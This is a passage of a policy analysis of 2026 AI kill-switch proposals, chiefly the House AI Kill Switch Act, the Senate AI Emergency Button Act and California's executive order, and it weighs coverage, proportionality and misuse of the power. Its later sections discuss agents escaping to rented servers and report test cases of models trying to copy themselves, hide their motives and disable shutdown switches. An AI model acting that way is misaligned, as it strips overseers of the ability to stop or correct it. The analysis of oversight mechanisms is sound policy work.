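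The bill's definition of a covered company requires that the company offer a system to others. Once a developer qualifies because of one model it sells, its duties seem to extend to all its systems that cost enough to develop, including unreleased ones. If so, the bill could cover a loop in which OpenAI or Anthropic uses an internal model to build its successor. A company that kept its most capable model to itself and sold nothing comparable would have no duties under the bill, however dangerous the model was.

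A model under development also becomes covered only when it has used enough computing power. If a run will eventually cost $300 million, the model is below the threshold for the first third of it. The revenue test would exclude even more models if it were read to require that the $500 million come from the model itself. A model first sold in 2026 earned nothing in 2025, so the newest systems would not be covered until at least the following year. The Secretary could correct this in the yearly update to the definitions that the bill requires.

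None of the four required capabilities explicitly includes halting training. Stopping inference would also stop an RL run, as with OpenAI's Control Room, but pretraining could continue because it doesn't need the model's outputs. The Secretary's emergency orders may go beyond the four listed actions, so the government might still order a developer to halt training. However, the developer would have no duty to prepare a switch for this in advance.

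The bill is also a poor fit for slow failures, because an emergency order requires an incident that has already happened. If a faulty gate accepts one harmful change after another, there may never be a single event that counts as an incident. The FDA's power to stop a device that will probably cause serious harm would suit such a case better, because it depends on the expected harm. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who supports the House bill, describes it as a power to act on a "credible risk" of catastrophe, but the bill uses that phrase only in the part on graduated measures.

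### The Senate, California and the United Kingdom

John Kennedy, a Republican senator, proposed a simpler measure, the AI Emergency Button Act. Anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States would have to build in a kill switch, and the developer would decide when to use it. On September 16, Kennedy asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Rand Paul, another Republican, objected, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

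Paul worried that an open-ended requirement could cover search engines and the software doctors use to check prescriptions. He proposed that a bipartisan committee study the risks first, but Kennedy rejected this as another delay. Addressing Paul's concern about scope doesn't require a study, since the House bill's thresholds would exclude most such software.

Kennedy's bill would make sure that somebody can stop a model, but it would not help when the developer can stop it and chooses not to. The House bill adds a second decision maker for that case, but it also creates a government power that officials could misuse.

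The day before Kennedy's attempt, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that Congress had no timetable for voting on any of its three prominent AI bills: Kennedy's, Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence, and a safety bill from Josh Hawley. Lieu wanted the House bill to pass within the year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). On November 12, Feldgoise and colleagues still described kill switch requirements as proposals. Any federal bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse.

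California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order on September 18 that doesn't require a kill switch, although many headlines linked it to one. Two state agencies had until November 16 to recommend whether the law should require one, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). Newsom conceded that the term "means a lot of things, depending on who you talk to", The Tribune's *California Governor issues Executive Order to hasten AI safeguards and “kill-switch” framework* reports. The state presented its group of advisers on September 23 in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026).

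The most useful part of the California proposal is that an independent organisation would check repeatedly that the kill switch works, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). The agencies were also to consider placing such organisations inside AI laboratories and adding loss of control to the incidents that developers must report. Even the verification law that California has already passed will be slow to implement, since the state has until May 1, 2027 to publish the criteria for organisations that apply to do this work. The legislature would have to pass a separate law to require a kill switch.

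Newsom's order on AI safety in California state agencies revives parts of a bill he vetoed in 2024, according to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026). That bill, SB 1047, would have required developers, before training a covered model, to be able to carry out a full shutdown, which the bill explicitly defined to include stopping the training. It therefore dealt with internal improvement loops more directly than the House bill does.

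UK export controls could cover some AI systems, but Mondaq notes that their main purpose is to stop high-risk technology from leaving the country. A member of Parliament proposed amending a forthcoming law to address AI that escapes human control, but the government has declined to take up the proposal.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Who can order a stop | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
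| US market access rule | In force | The broker, through preset limits | Orders above the limits never reach the market |
| EU kill function for trading | In force | The trading firm and, in some cases, the trading venue | Existing orders stay in the market |
| FDA change control plans | In force | The manufacturer; the FDA if serious harm is probable | Significant changes outside the plan stay out of use |
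| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Applies from December 2027 at the earliest | The person overseeing the system | The system keeps running |
| EU powers over general-purpose models | In force | The Commission | The model stays on the market |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill; lapses on January 3 unless passed | The developer; the Secretary of Homeland Security after an incident | The model keeps running, or stays stopped after an order |
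| AI Emergency Button Act | Bill; blocked in September and lapses on January 3 unless passed | The developer | The model keeps running |
| California's executive order | Recommendations were due on November 16 | Nobody yet | Companies' own rules apply |

### Shutting down more than necessary

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026), Klaassen and Frazier object that the proposals leave it dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. The House bill clearly specifies only who would use it. What it would shut off matters because thousands of businesses may rely on the same model, so stopping that model to deal with one attacker could also disable hospital software and every customer-support agent built on it.

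Supporters can reply that the bill allows smaller steps. Suppose an attack through a popular model has a 2% chance of causing $10 billion in harm if nobody acts, an expected loss of $200 million. Shutting the model down for a day removes the risk but costs its users $50 million. Blocking the suspicious accounts costs $1 million and removes 90% of the risk, for a total expected cost of $21 million including the remaining risk. Blocking is the better choice as long as it removes at least about three quarters of the risk.

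This reply depends on the switches that developers build, and the bill does not guarantee a full range of them. The bill also requires an order to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident, but does not mention the damage that the stop itself would do. The Secretary must consider possible disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the general rules, but has no stated duty to do so when issuing an order. Adding that duty would be a simple improvement.

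### Misuse of the power

A government could use a shutdown power to punish a company it dislikes or help a competitor. According to Mondaq, the line between national security and economic protectionism is already blurring, and other countries that depend on American AI are exposed because a single letter can cut them off. The broad loss-of-control category adds to this worry, since officials could probably find some unintended behaviour in any large model.

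The House bill requires the Secretary to consult two other officials, report each order to Congress and defend it in court if the developer appeals. But a request for reconsideration goes to the same Secretary who gave the order, who can reject it by not replying. Sah and Stiglitz's analysis suggests a better arrangement, in which one official could order a short stop but extending it would require new evidence and the agreement of several officials.

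The sponsors reply that the government has already shut down models under a law that fits the problem badly, so a dedicated law with defined incidents and a route of appeal would be an improvement. That is a fair point about procedure, but the bill would leave the export power in place, so a government that found the new procedure inconvenient could still use export law. To restrain officials as well as developers, Congress would also have to limit the use of export law to shut down models.

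### No single point to switch off

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) objects that no red button exists, because companies can turn off individual servers but powerful AI systems run across many of them. This is less of an obstacle within one company. With OpenAI's Control Room, for example, one decision can stop a research job however many machines it uses. Mondaq adds that nearly all current AI systems run in third-party data centres, where disconnecting users is fairly easy.

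The objection is stronger once an agent acts outside its developer's systems. Feldgoise and colleagues distinguish the levels at which someone could intervene, from the chips and buildings an AI system runs on to the software and communication links through which it acts. A different organisation may control each level.

A useful order therefore has to identify the source of the incident, the least disruptive measure that would stop it, and the organisation that can carry it out. Feldgoise and colleagues also want officials to know in advance how to reach that organisation and check the result. They compare AI kill switches with the safety systems that halt refineries and chemical plants when conditions become hazardous. Engineers know where a plant's pipes and valves are, but an escaped agent may be running on rented servers that its developer doesn't know about.

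The House bill's emergency orders apply only to covered developers. A cloud company that sells access to a large model might qualify, but one that only rents out servers would not. If an agent had moved to such servers, the Secretary could order its developer to shut the model down, but the agent might keep running even if the developer obeyed promptly. To deal with escapes, a government also needs authority over organisations such as server companies, or at least an agreement with them about whom to call outside working hours.

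### Copies and models that resist

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights so that anyone can run a copy, and they cannot later shut those copies down. Mondaq notes that a remote switch on a user's own machine works only if the machine accepts outside commands and its owner hasn't disabled the switch. The House bill directs the Secretary to consider how developers release their weights when deciding which systems to cover, but it doesn't resolve this problem. Requiring a working shutdown of every copy of an open-weight model would amount to a ban on publishing the weights. If the rules excluded these models, the duty would fall only on developers that can already cut off access.

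A model might also resist being shut down. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* says that models have already been caught trying to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable a switch. Hamza Chaudhry, who supports the bill, describes attempts to disable oversight and make copies in controlled testing. That shows models can try these things under test conditions, but not how often they would succeed elsewhere. A separate shutdown module like the one Carey recommends would help if a model disabled a switch, but not if a copy of the model were already running on another company's computers.

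The German broadcaster DW objects that the House bill would still depend on the cooperation of profit-driven companies. Audits and daily fines give them a reason to cooperate, and giving officials direct control of the servers would create another target for attackers and make the shutdown power easier to misuse. But an audit comes after the company has confirmed that it carried out the order, so during the incident the government would have to rely on the developer's own report.

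The bill's most valuable provision for dealing with copies of a model may be in its definition of loss of control. A model that gained unauthorised access to its own weights would count as an incident, even if no copy had been taken elsewhere. The government could then order a stop while the developer still controlled every machine involved. This would work only if the developer noticed the access and reported it long before the 15-day deadline, because copying the weights could take far less time.
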